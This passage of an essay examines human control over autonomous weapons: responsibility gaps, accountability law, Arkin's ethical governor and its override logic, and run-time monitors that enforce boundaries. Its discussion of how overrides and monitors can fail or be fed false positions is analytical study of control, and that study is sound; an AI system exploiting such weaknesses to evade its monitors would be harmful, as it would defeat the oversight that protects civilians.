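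The first condition for human control in "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" is tracking. The whole system, including its people and procedures, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, an operator may attack tanks because they are enemy tanks in action with no civilians nearby. If a crew surrenders or a civilian bus arrives, that reason no longer holds and the attack should stop. Tracking doesn't require a person to trigger each attack. A missile that breaks off when a bus appears tracks the operator's reasons better than one whose strike an operator approves based on misleading information.

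The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado fell short of both conditions. Its software responded to a flight profile that friendly jets could share, and its crew didn't know how easily the system could misidentify a friendly jet as a missile.

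Critics find the idea vague. Tracking depends on whose reasons count, and a designer, a commander and a farmer will have different ones. There is also no set threshold for how much understanding tracing requires. Defenders can answer that the law of armed conflict already relies on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which lawyers have made more precise case by case. Horowitz and Scharre also offered a more practical version in a 2015 primer, under which operators should make informed and conscious decisions, have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon they have been trained to control. An inspector could check most of that. The vagueness is still a problem, because a government can endorse "meaningful" control without changing anything.

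The objection that humans are too slow is harder to answer. If eight missiles are heading for a ship or a city, insisting on a separate human decision for each will get people killed. Humans can also add mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes did. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept automatic missile defence, because their conditions allow people to exercise control in advance, by limiting where, when and against what the weapon fires. Those limits count as control only if someone has checked them against the friendly and civilian traffic actually present, and the Patriot rules did not meet that requirement. The objection has little force where there is time to look, as with the tanks.

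### From approving to monitoring

American doctrine may be moving from human approval towards human veto. A Bloomberg News report from June 2026, carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine says that in current systems "a human initiates actions", while in future ones "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI output, holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

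A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The disputed passage is about the future, so the official's statement may well be true today. But the change the passage describes would reverse what happens when the person monitoring the system is tired, overloaded or wrong to trust the screen. Because the text is unpublished, outsiders cannot see what safeguards would accompany the change.

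Automation could also improve human checks. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope software will compare proposed targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. That might help prevent strikes like the one in the Iranian city of Minab, which hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and killed an estimated 120 children. According to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), the technology scholar Kevin Baker blames old information in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, since the school had been part of the base until 2016 at the latest. If Baker is right, a person approving the strike from the same record would not have caught the error, but a check against public maps might have.

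Several senators want to put human responsibility into law. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. The bill calls for operators to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene in or end its use of force, but only "when appropriate given system design". This qualifier is worse than the guide's, because whether a weapon needs an override would depend on how it was designed. Other parts of the bill better address the Patriot's problems. The Pentagon would have to test regularly whether operators can still identify targets by hand, and operators could report doubts about a weapon or its controls without fear of reprisal.

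Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) four days later. It covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets, and it would name a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. The display would have to show the quality and sufficiency of its data, which could warn an operator that the picture is old. But the bill defines the accountable commander as the highest-ranking officer in the weapon's chain of command, who may have plenty of authority but never see the display.

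The Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of Kelly's proposal into its draft of the annual defence bill, although Liang reports that the text mostly follows another bill, by Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft would require ways to supervise and stop a weapon, a fail-safe means of manual control, and records of how the weapon chose its targets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would also essentially ban lethal force by AI or autonomous technology without "appropriate levels of human judgment", giving the directive's old phrase the force of law. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi whom Small Wars Journal quotes, calls the provision a step forward but fears that, without ways to hold people accountable, it may preserve only the appearance of human control.

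None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July to open debate on its bill, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version that month by 216 to 212. In mid-November, committee staff were still negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic majorities.

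In September, negotiators weakened the UN draft on autonomous weapons by removing a provision on human verification of targets. Without verification, a state could satisfy a requirement for human judgment by having an operator accept the software's label for a target without checking it. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed in November for quick, binding rules, against opposition from the United States, Israel and Russia.

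### When a nominal override is an ethical failure

A weapon without an override, such as an artillery shell, doesn't wrong anybody merely by lacking one. A useless override is more dangerous than none if officials rely on it. They may accept software that makes more mistakes because they expect an operator to catch them, or send the weapon somewhere they would otherwise have ruled out. Military Standard 882E can add to the temptation to rely on such an override, because a programme office gets a lighter software inspection if it counts a hurried operator with an override button as an independent safeguard.

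A nominal override is therefore an ethical failure of design when a real safeguard would have reduced the risk to people, and those who designed or approved the override could have known that operators would be unable to use it. The designers have failed the farmer, even before anyone dies, if the aircraft's operator has three seconds to judge each target from a picture in which a harvester looks like a tank.

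Officials can test whether an override works. Some airport screening machines insert false images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to check whether security staff notice them. A programme office could likewise include wrongly targeted harvesters, buses and surrendering crews in realistic exercises and count how often operators stop the attack. By the rule of three, if operators stop all of 60 such attacks, the office can be 95 per cent confident that they would miss no more than about 5 per cent under the same conditions. An alert volunteer with one screen will do better than a crew at war, so the exercise has to include the real display, the real number of aircraft per operator and the last hour of a long shift.

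An urgent need may excuse fielding a weapon before these tests are complete, especially one that defends a base against missiles, but the programme office should still not tell commanders that the override will protect civilians. Until someone has measured how well the override works, the office should set the weapon's limits as if the operator will catch no errors.

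## Failures for which no one can be held responsible

Suppose the human override on an armed aircraft fails, the aircraft kills a farmer, and the operator, the programmers and the commander each have a good excuse. Some philosophers conclude that armies should not use weapons that create such responsibility gaps.

### Sparrow's argument

The best-known version of the argument is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody ordered the attack. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument has five steps:

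1. Armies fight justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the people they kill.
2. If a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills people wrongly, it is unfair to hold its programmers responsible.
3. It is also unfair to hold the commander who sent it responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. Armies therefore act wrongly if they use such weapons.

Sparrow calls a machine "sufficiently autonomous" if it learns from experience and revises its own aims, so that the orders it receives influence its actions without determining them. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, distinguishes this kind of argument from worries about the spread or abuse of such weapons. If Sparrow is right, using these weapons would be wrong even if governments controlled them carefully.

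### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that we treat enemy soldiers like vermin if nobody can be held responsible for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The premise also matters in practice, because courts can't enforce the rules of war against people nobody can identify.

Sparrow accepts that people die in accidents in every war and that sometimes nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he includes anti-personnel mines among them because nobody decides who will step on one.

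Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that engineers already have a way of dealing with such deaths. If a bridge collapses, the driver is responsible if he took a seven-ton lorry over it when it was signed for five, and the builder is responsible if he put too much sand in the concrete. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to build a stronger one. They argue that a robot could likewise kill some civilians without anyone being blameworthy, provided that it puts civilians at less risk than an all-human army would and that the remaining risk is as low as technology allows.

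A single death can't show whether a weapon meets such a standard. Simpson and Müller compare it to an anti-malaria drug, which doctors can't judge by one patient's hallucinations. Suppose officials allow one mistaken killing per thousand attacks. In 5,000 attacks they would expect about five, and ten or more would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. Ten would therefore be good grounds for suspecting that the fleet kills by mistake more often than officials allowed and that somebody is to blame, but this test works only if somebody counts the mistaken killings.

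### Programmers, commanders and machines

Sparrow gives the programmers two defences. If they told the buyer about a weakness, the buyer accepted the risk by using the weapon anyway. And if the machine learns, its behaviour may depend more on its experience than on its original code, so blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

The first defence works only if the warning reached someone who could act on it. The second overlooks that engineers, unlike parents, can decide whether their creation keeps learning after it leaves them. If they let a weapon learn in the field and nobody tests what it has learned, its unpredictability results from their decision.

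Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target. But he thinks this reasoning no longer applies once a weapon really chooses its own targets. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but understand too little to deserve punishment.

Simpson and Müller use the same example against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and Simpson and Müller think Kony is clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who can't do it competently, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver take the car out alone.

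Kony is an easy case, because he wanted people killed. A careful commander may hope that the aircraft will hit only tanks. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that such a commander controls the risk but not how it turns out. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which the commander gives a certain order, and would not happen without the order. The commander therefore controls whether the aircraft goes out and endangers farmers, but not whether it hits this harvester, because in a similar situation it might have hit a tank.

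Himmelreich compares this to a mountain rescue in which the leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader may not deserve blame but still has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise to the families. If the commander did the same, the farmer's relatives would get most of what Sparrow says they are entitled to. They would still have no one to punish, and Sparrow would still think it unfair to punish a commander for a choice the machine made.

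Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, which they call a "blank check". This is less unfair than blaming someone who didn't volunteer. But a person who can't refuse to send the weapon would only be taking the blame for other people's decisions.

Few writers propose putting the machine itself on trial. Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering, and that if a machine could suffer in a way we cared about, we would have to mourn its death as we mourn a soldier's. Replacing soldiers with such machines would then defeat its own purpose. Scrapping or retraining a faulty program might prevent another death, which is one purpose of punishment, but the farmer's family still couldn't ask the program why it killed him.

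The premise about the commander is the weakest of the five steps. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, goes further and argues that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent institutional choice and isn't inherent in the technology. That is slightly too strong, because even a careful institution will cause some deaths for which nobody deserves blame. But whoever decided to run the risk can still be made to explain why.

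### When a person chose the target

Sparrow's argument barely applies to the armed aircraft while its radio link works. He writes that requiring human approval for lethal force avoids the problem in the short to medium term, but he expects armies to drop the requirement eventually because enemies can attack the link and machines react faster than people.

Sparrow also describes a case in which human approval doesn't fully solve the problem. A fighter pilot's computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and the pilot has seconds to act on them. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. An operator whose screen labels a harvester as a tank is in the same position.

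When a semi-autonomous weapon fails, the usual difficulty is that many people share responsibility. For example, an operator may have chosen the target group, an engineer set the confidence threshold for firing, a manager accepted the error rate, and a commander sent the aircraft over farmland at harvest time. Each can blame the others. This is not a responsibility gap, because an investigator who knew all the facts could say what each person did wrong.

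The argument applies a little more if the link is dead and the software loses the third tank in smoke and locks on to the harvester instead, because nobody selected that target. But the designers decided to let the software pick up a target again after losing it, and they can be held responsible for that decision.

### Blaming the nearest operator

When many people share responsibility, the public may blame whoever was closest to the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

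One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and they pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. They could have recovered by pushing the nose down, but the stall became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports mostly led with the pilots' mistakes.

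Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. According to the police, the driver had been streaming a television programme, so the driver deserved some of the blame. But Uber had assigned the driver to watch a car that mostly drove itself, a task people are known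 to do badly.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The screen indicated that the dose had not been delivered, so operators could not know about the error unless a patient complained of pain. Investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known, and patients and their families sued the manufacturer.

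These cases illustrate the idea well but don't show how often it applies. American military inquiries often end with nobody punished, as they did after Flight 655 and the Kabul strike. The designers of a bad display can escape blame whether the public blames the operator or an inquiry excuses everyone.

Operators may also blame themselves. In his 2008 paper on design, Sparrow argued that the worst systems for operators' mental health are those that leave them believing they could have changed an outcome when they couldn't. A weapon with a useless override leaves its operator with this false belief every time it kills the wrong person.

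### What the law does with a mistake

An operator who honestly mistakes a harvester for a tank has probably not committed a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the state of mind the crime requires. Under the law of armed conflict, the belief should also be reasonable given the information available. American military lawyers cite the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. Judges at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him.

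Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that war crimes must be wilful, which courts usually take to mean intentional or reckless. Ordinary negligence isn't enough. A reckless person knows that harm may follow and goes ahead anyway. If a commander knows that the software makes a mistake in one attack in twenty at harvest time, and still sends the system over farmland in that season for little military gain, that may be a crime. A commander who never thought to ask about harvesters was probably only negligent.

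The Rome Statute usually requires more: the accused must intend the result or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The official who approved the fifty aircraft could be nearly certain that they would kill somebody by mistake. But a court would probably consider each attack separately, and knowing that an attack has a one in a thousand chance of killing somebody by mistake does not amount to knowing that it will.

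*Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) points out that intent, knowledge and recklessness are all harder to establish if the software malfunctions or misreads its sensors. One remedy would be to make negligence a war crime. Crootof objects that carelessness causes a great deal of harm in war, including road accidents and shootings at checkpoints, so every commander would become a war criminal and the term would lose its meaning.

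Another remedy is command responsibility, under which superiors are liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Oimann's *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* examines whether it could close the gap. The doctrine is hard to apply to software because it was developed for human subordinates, and software can't commit crimes.

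A state may owe reparation even if no individual is guilty. If its armed forces break international law, it must repair the damage, usually with money. But if the operator's mistake was reasonable, the state can argue that nobody broke the law. States often prefer to pay without admitting fault, as the United States did after Flight 655.

Crootof's solution borrows from tort law, which lets people claim compensation for civil wrongs such as careless driving. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of war for which the state must pay. For autonomous weapons, Crootof proposes strict liability, which means that victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Domestic courts already hold the owners of dangerous animals strictly liable. If victims had to prove carelessness, a state that took reasonable care would pay nothing, however many attacks it made. Under strict liability,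 each extra attack increases the compensation the state can expect to pay, so it has a reason to attack less often as well as more carefully.

Whether this would protect farmers depends on how much the state has to pay for each death. The improvement that would save five farmers costs $20 million, so it pays for itself only if the state would otherwise have to pay more than $4 million per death. American condolence payments for deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan were usually a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, the five deaths would cost $25,000, and a state that cared only about money would not buy the improvement.

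The strict liability Crootof proposes covers only weapons that select their own targets, so it would not apply to most of the armed aircraft's mistakes. It would also give states another reason to call a weapon semi-autonomous. Crootof's later article with the same title, *War Torts* (2022), proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. The farmer's family would then receive compensation however the Pentagon classified the aircraft.

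Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that victims also need to see a guilty person condemned, and that punishment deters others. These are good reasons to prosecute anyone who ignored a known danger, especially since a rich state might treat compensation as a routine cost of war. But if nobody is guilty, it is better to pay the family and explain what happened than to find a scapegoat. Persuading states to agree is the bigger obstacle. According to Crootof, only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 2016, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them.

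### Records and named owners

These remedies work only if investigators can find out what happened. Sparrow drew three requirements from this in 2008. Designers should expect to share responsibility if a design error kills civilians or friendly troops. Somebody should be clearly responsible for each function of the system and for the system as a whole. The weapon should have a robust link to its operator and record telemetry showing where it was, what its sensors detected and what commands it received.

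Without the tapes from the *Vincennes*, for example, investigators would have had to rely much more on what the crew mistakenly remembered.

For the harvester, a programme office could start with the questions an investigator would ask and give each one a record and an owner.

| Question | Record needed | Named owner |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the target group, and when? | Approval with name, time and the picture it was based on | Commander of the mission |
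| What did the operator see? | Copy of the screen, including the age of the video | Lead designer of the display |
| Why did the software choose the harvester? | Sensor data, confidence scores and software version | Lead engineer for target recognition |
| Could anyone have stopped the attack? | State of the link, and every command sent and received | Lead engineer for communications |
| Who accepted the error rate? | Test results and signed risk acceptance | Official who signed |

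The copy of the screen is especially important to the operator. If the log shows only that the operator pressed "approve", they look guilty, but the copy may show that anyone would have mistaken the harvester for a tank.

Crootof warns that even the designers of a neural network, a program that learns from examples, may not be able to explain why it acted as it did. Engineers who have the sensor data and the exact version of the software can replay the scene and change one detail at a time until the mistake disappears, though such records can't fully solve the problem.

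Keeping records is harder on a weapon than on an airliner. A missile destroys its own camera, jamming can stop the aircraft from transmitting, and an enemy may recover the wreck. Designers can have the aircraft send what it can while the link works and store the rest in an encrypted, crash-resistant recorder. Some recorders will still be lost. Even in peacetime, searchers took two years to recover those of Flight 447.

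Naming an owner for each function doesn't help if the owner has no power over it. If the engineer in charge of target recognition can't delay the weapon's release into service, the programme office has only chosen in advance whom to blame. The owner needs the authority to refuse approval and the money to fix what is wrong.

### A weapon that harms nobody and keeps no record

Suppose the fifty aircraft complete their service without a reported civilian death, but the contractor never fitted a usable recorder. If an ethical failure requires harm, this omission isn't one. A rifle has no recorder either, and nobody considers that unethical.

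A soldier who fires a rifle usually sees the target and can give evidence afterwards. If software finds a vehicle after the link has failed, there is no human witness, so only a record can show what happened. Without one, "no reported deaths" may mean that nobody checked the wrecks. Officials also can't tell whether the software makes more mistakes than they allowed, so they may use software with the same fault in the next war.

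The designers wronged the people whom the aircraft put at risk. Those people were entitled to an explanation if something went wrong, and the designers made it impossible for anyone to give them one. Similarly, a driver who removes the number plates from a car wrongs other road users even if there is never an accident.

Leaving out the recorder is therefore an ethical failure if those responsible could feasibly have fitted one and knew why it was needed, though a much less serious failure than killing the farmer. If the designers fitted a good recorder and lightning destroyed it, they did nothing wrong. If they left it out to save weight, they gave too little importance to the people below. Leaving it out so that nobody could trace a mistake to them would be considerably worse.

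## Building ethical limits into the design

Recorders and named owners matter most after someone has died, but engineers and philosophers have also proposed building ethical limits into the weapon, so that it attacks fewer people it shouldn't. Some proposals restrict what the weapon may attack or when it may fire. Others change what the operator sees, or what the programme office must show before deployment.

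### Machines that attack only weapons

John Canning's 2006 slides, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, proposed that machines should target machines and people should target people. Canning was an engineer at the US Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. Under his proposal, software could find and destroy enemy weapons by itself, but a human operator would take over whenever the target was a person. His reasons were partly financial, since a large fleet is very expensive if every armed machine needs an operator. The law doesn't require this restriction, since enemy soldiers and their rifles are both lawful targets.

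Canning and Dabringer, in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, compare the enemy to an archer. The machine may attack the bow or the arrow but not the archer. Canning's "dream machine" would take a soldier's rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces. Against a tank, the machine might put a hole through the gun barrel instead of destroying the tank with its crew inside. Canning also wants the machine to warn enemies before attacking their weapon, so that they can abandon it. A tank crew that wanted to surrender would be much safer if the machine warned them and disabled their gun than if it fired a Hellfire missile at the tank.

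Some older weapons already fit the rule. The Captor mine, for example, released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine, but not that of a surface ship. Similarly, Directive 3000.09 exempts certain operator-supervised weapons from senior review only if they select objects and not people.

Sparrow doubts that the rule would protect civilians. In some places tribesmen may carry AK-47s by custom, and a machine that looks for rifles can't easily tell them from insurgents. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) likewise argues, more broadly, that detecting a firearm doesn't make its holder a valid target, even if software also considers the person's clothes, gestures, height and location. Canning could reply that his machine would only take the tribesman's rifle. But armed forces have missiles, not robots that can saw through a rifle, and a missile aimed at a rifle also kills the person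 holding it.

Sparrow's other example is a mortar fired from a hospital car park. The mortar is a weapon and a lawful target, so Canning's rule allows attacking it, but the explosion could kill so many patients that the attack would be disproportionate. The same problem arises with the third tank, which has a bus beside it.

The rule also depends on the software recognising weapons correctly. Canning cites Patriot as a precedent because it attacks missiles rather than people, but in 2003 it mistook friendly jets for missiles. A rule against attacking farm machinery would not protect a farmer if the software classified the harvester as a tank.

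### The ethical governor

Arkin proposed a program that checks each attack just before the weapon fires. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. With money from the US Army, his team at Georgia Tech built a prototype and tested it on a simulated drone. The drone's ordinary software proposes an attack, and the governor allows or blocks it in five steps:

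1. It checks whether the software is sure enough of the target. Somebody sets the required level of certainty before the mission.
2. It goes through a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, such as "do not attack a hospital". If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
3. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order from the rules of engagement, such as "engage enemy convoys". Without one, it blocks the attack even if the target is lawful.
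4. It estimates the collateral damage from different weapons and release points, and checks whether the damage is acceptable for a target of this importance.
5. If the attack passes every check, the governor gives permission to fire.

In logical notation, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", the rule is

permission = C ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ D

C means the software is certain enough of the target, and D means the expected damage is acceptable. Each F is a prohibition the attack would break, and each O is an obligation that applies. One broken prohibition is enough to stop the attack, and one obligation is enough to justify it.

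For step 4, a human rates the target's importance from 1 to 5. The prototype allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The team invented these values for the demonstration. A real force would need to choose its own, and that choice involves most of the moral judgment.

The team based one simulated mission on a real decision from 2006, when American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated drone identified the fighters and proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because they were in a cemetery, which it classified as protected cultural property. That was the right result, but the rule was crude, because an enemy who learned of it could park tanks in a cemetery to protect them.

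In another mission, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a block of flats on another and a taxi to the south. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb without damaging either building. The bomb might still kill the people in the taxi, but the governor allowed this as low collateral damage.

That result shows a weakness in the algorithm. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries a smaller one only if the damage is too high for the target's importance. In the team's invented figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire had a 20 per cent chance but endangered civilians only within 20 feet. The drone carried four Hellfires, and if each had an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one succeeding was 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. The governor never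 compared the two weapons because the bomb had already passed the damage test, but a careful commander might well have chosen the Hellfires for a target of such low importance.

### Overriding the governor

In the design described by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), an operator can override the governor to stop an attack or to allow one it has blocked. One operator can stop an attack at once, but allowing a blocked attack is much harder. The operator must first read and tick off every rule the attack would break, and then two authorised people must each send a code. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

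Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the override that allows attacks, so that the system can err only by holding fire. This would remove one way to commit a war crime, but nobody could correct the governor if it mistook a barn for a clinic while tanks behind the barn were shelling friendly troops. A commander could still send a crewed aircraft if one were close enough.

The prototype's design combines the governor's decision with the operator's override using an exclusive OR function, so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided.

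| Governor | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| Permission to fire | Off | Can fire |
| Permission to fire | On | Cannot fire |

This is a risky way to build a stop button. Suppose the governor has given permission, the operator sees the bus and switches on the override, and the aircraft holds fire. A second later, the governor detects the bus too and withdraws permission. The override is still on, so according to the table the weapon can now fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software can identify which kind of override it has received. A safer design would have a separate stop signal that always prevents firing.

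Arkin and colleagues also built a "responsibility advisor", partly in answer to Sparrow's argument about responsibility gaps. Before a mission, the operator reads and accepts each obligation the weapon will act on, then types their name to take responsibility. In the published test, an experimenter played an untrained user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared, but this doesn't show whether real operators would heed them. A signature does little to protect the farmer if the operator doesn't know how often the software mistakes harvesters for tanks, and it could make the operator easy to blame.

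### Facts the sensors cannot supply

An ethical governor relies on what other software reports, whereas a steam engine's governor responds directly to the engine's speed. If the recognition software is 97 per cent sure that a harvester is a tank and the mission requires 95 per cent certainty, the governor won't prohibit attacking it. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate recognition was a major assumption of their work. Their algorithm also forbids attacking people who have surrendered, but doesn't specify how a camera would recognise surrender.

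Stored information can also be wrong. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* discusses the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav supply agency but picked the wrong building, and their databases of sites to avoid still listed the embassy at its old address. A governor that relied on those databases would have allowed the attack.

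The British roboticist Noel Sharkey thinks bad data is only part of the problem. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), he argued that robots can neither tell fighters from civilians nor make sure that the military gain outweighs the civilian deaths. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, he called for a ban on letting mobile robots choose human targets, and blamed some of the enthusiasm for them on misunderstandings of what AI can do. Recognition software has improved enormously since then, so his objection about telling people apart is weaker where the difference is visible, but just as strong where it depends on what someone intends. Better sensors don't answer his objection about proportionality, because no sensor can measure the military value of destroying a tank.

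Canning and Dabringer have more practical doubts. Almost no complex program is free of bugs when it first goes into service, and nobody would know when they had fixed the last bug in an ethics program. Government lawyers also told Canning that a machine that targeted people by itself was unlikely to pass a legal review. The legal objection reflects American practice around 2010, which could change.

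Arkin's main reply, in *Counterpoint*, is to limit such weapons to missions with "bounded morality", where the designers can foresee the moral questions. His examples include clearing rooms, countering snipers, guarding the border between the two Koreas, and intense wars between states. Room clearing is a poor example, because a family may be hiding behind the door, but the Korean border zone has very few civilians. Sparrow agrees that narrow settings make it much easier to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, though he thinks attacks on infantry in cities will probably remain unethical for the foreseeable future.

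Arkin also compares the governor with the people it would replace. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he cited the Vincennes, whose crew distorted information to fit what they expected, and suggested that engineers could build robots that don't do this. The point is fair for the Vincennes but less reassuring for Patriot, where the mistake came from the software. In 2017 Arkin thought ethical software was probably a decade or two from the battlefield, and Communications of the ACM had earlier reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use his system.

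On the armed aircraft, a governor would work best as a second check after the operator approves an attack. If it could only block attacks, its mistakes would make the mission fail but would not kill the farmer. Operators would still have to know how often it fails to recognize a civilian, or they may approve doubtful targets because they assume the governor will block any wrongful attack.

### Monitors that enforce a boundary

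A run-time monitor is a small program that blocks or replaces unsafe commands from a complicated one. Engineers can check every path through a monitor that only compares an aircraft's position with a line on a map, but they can't check every decision that a tank-recognition program might make.

The 2021 Department of Defense guide coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point at which something reviews the software's plan before the system carries it out. A deterministic program gives the same answer to the same input, which makes it much easier to test. The guide uses the term loosely, since it also covers approval by a human operator, who may not answer the same question the same way each time. Where an operator can't supervise a function, the guide recommends checkpoints that limit how long it runs, where it runs and how it may move the vehicle.

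The guide cites F3269-17, an ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft, as a model. Under this standard, a safety monitor watches the aircraft's complex software and, if the aircraft is about to break a limit, switches control to a simpler recovery program that engineers have thoroughly checked.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. An aircraft flying at speed v and banking at angle φ turns in a circle of radius

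r = v² / (g × tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 80 metres a second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 1,130 metres. If the aircraft is flying straight at the boundary, the monitor takes two seconds to react and the navigation may be 50 metres out, then the recovery program must take over about 1,340 metres before the line. If an enemy feeds the aircraft a false position, the monitor will enforce the boundary in the wrong place, so it needs its own independent means of navigation.

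For the six tanks, the monitor could allow a launch only if the missile will land inside the area the operator marked, the approval will still be valid when it lands, and the software hasn't lost track of the vehicle. These checks would prevent several of the failures described earlier. The aircraft couldn't follow a tank into the market square or attack on an expired approval.

However, the monitor couldn't assess proportionality. If a bus were beside the third tank, but the tank's location, the time and the approval were unchanged, the monitor would receive the same inputs as it would without the bus. Because it is deterministic, it would have to allow the attack in both cases or block it in both.

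Engineers could add a count of the people near the tank, but the count would have to come from recognition software, whose mistakes the monitor was meant to guard against. Even a perfect count wouldn't determine whether an attack was excessive. An attack that risks four bus passengers may be excessive if the tank has run out of fuel, but lawful if it is about to fire on a crowded field hospital. A commander can decide in advance that the aircraft must hold fire if anyone is within 50 metres, and the monitor can enforce that limit. But the commander has then made the moral judgement, and the monitor can't detect when circumstances have made it a bad one.

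Arkin's UNODA chapter describes tests of similar boundaries at the US Naval Postgraduate School, on underwater vehicles whose software checks a mission for violations while it is under way. In these tests, a vehicle finished its search without entering forbidden areas. This approach suits the sea floor, where forbidden areas don't move, better than a street full of traffic.

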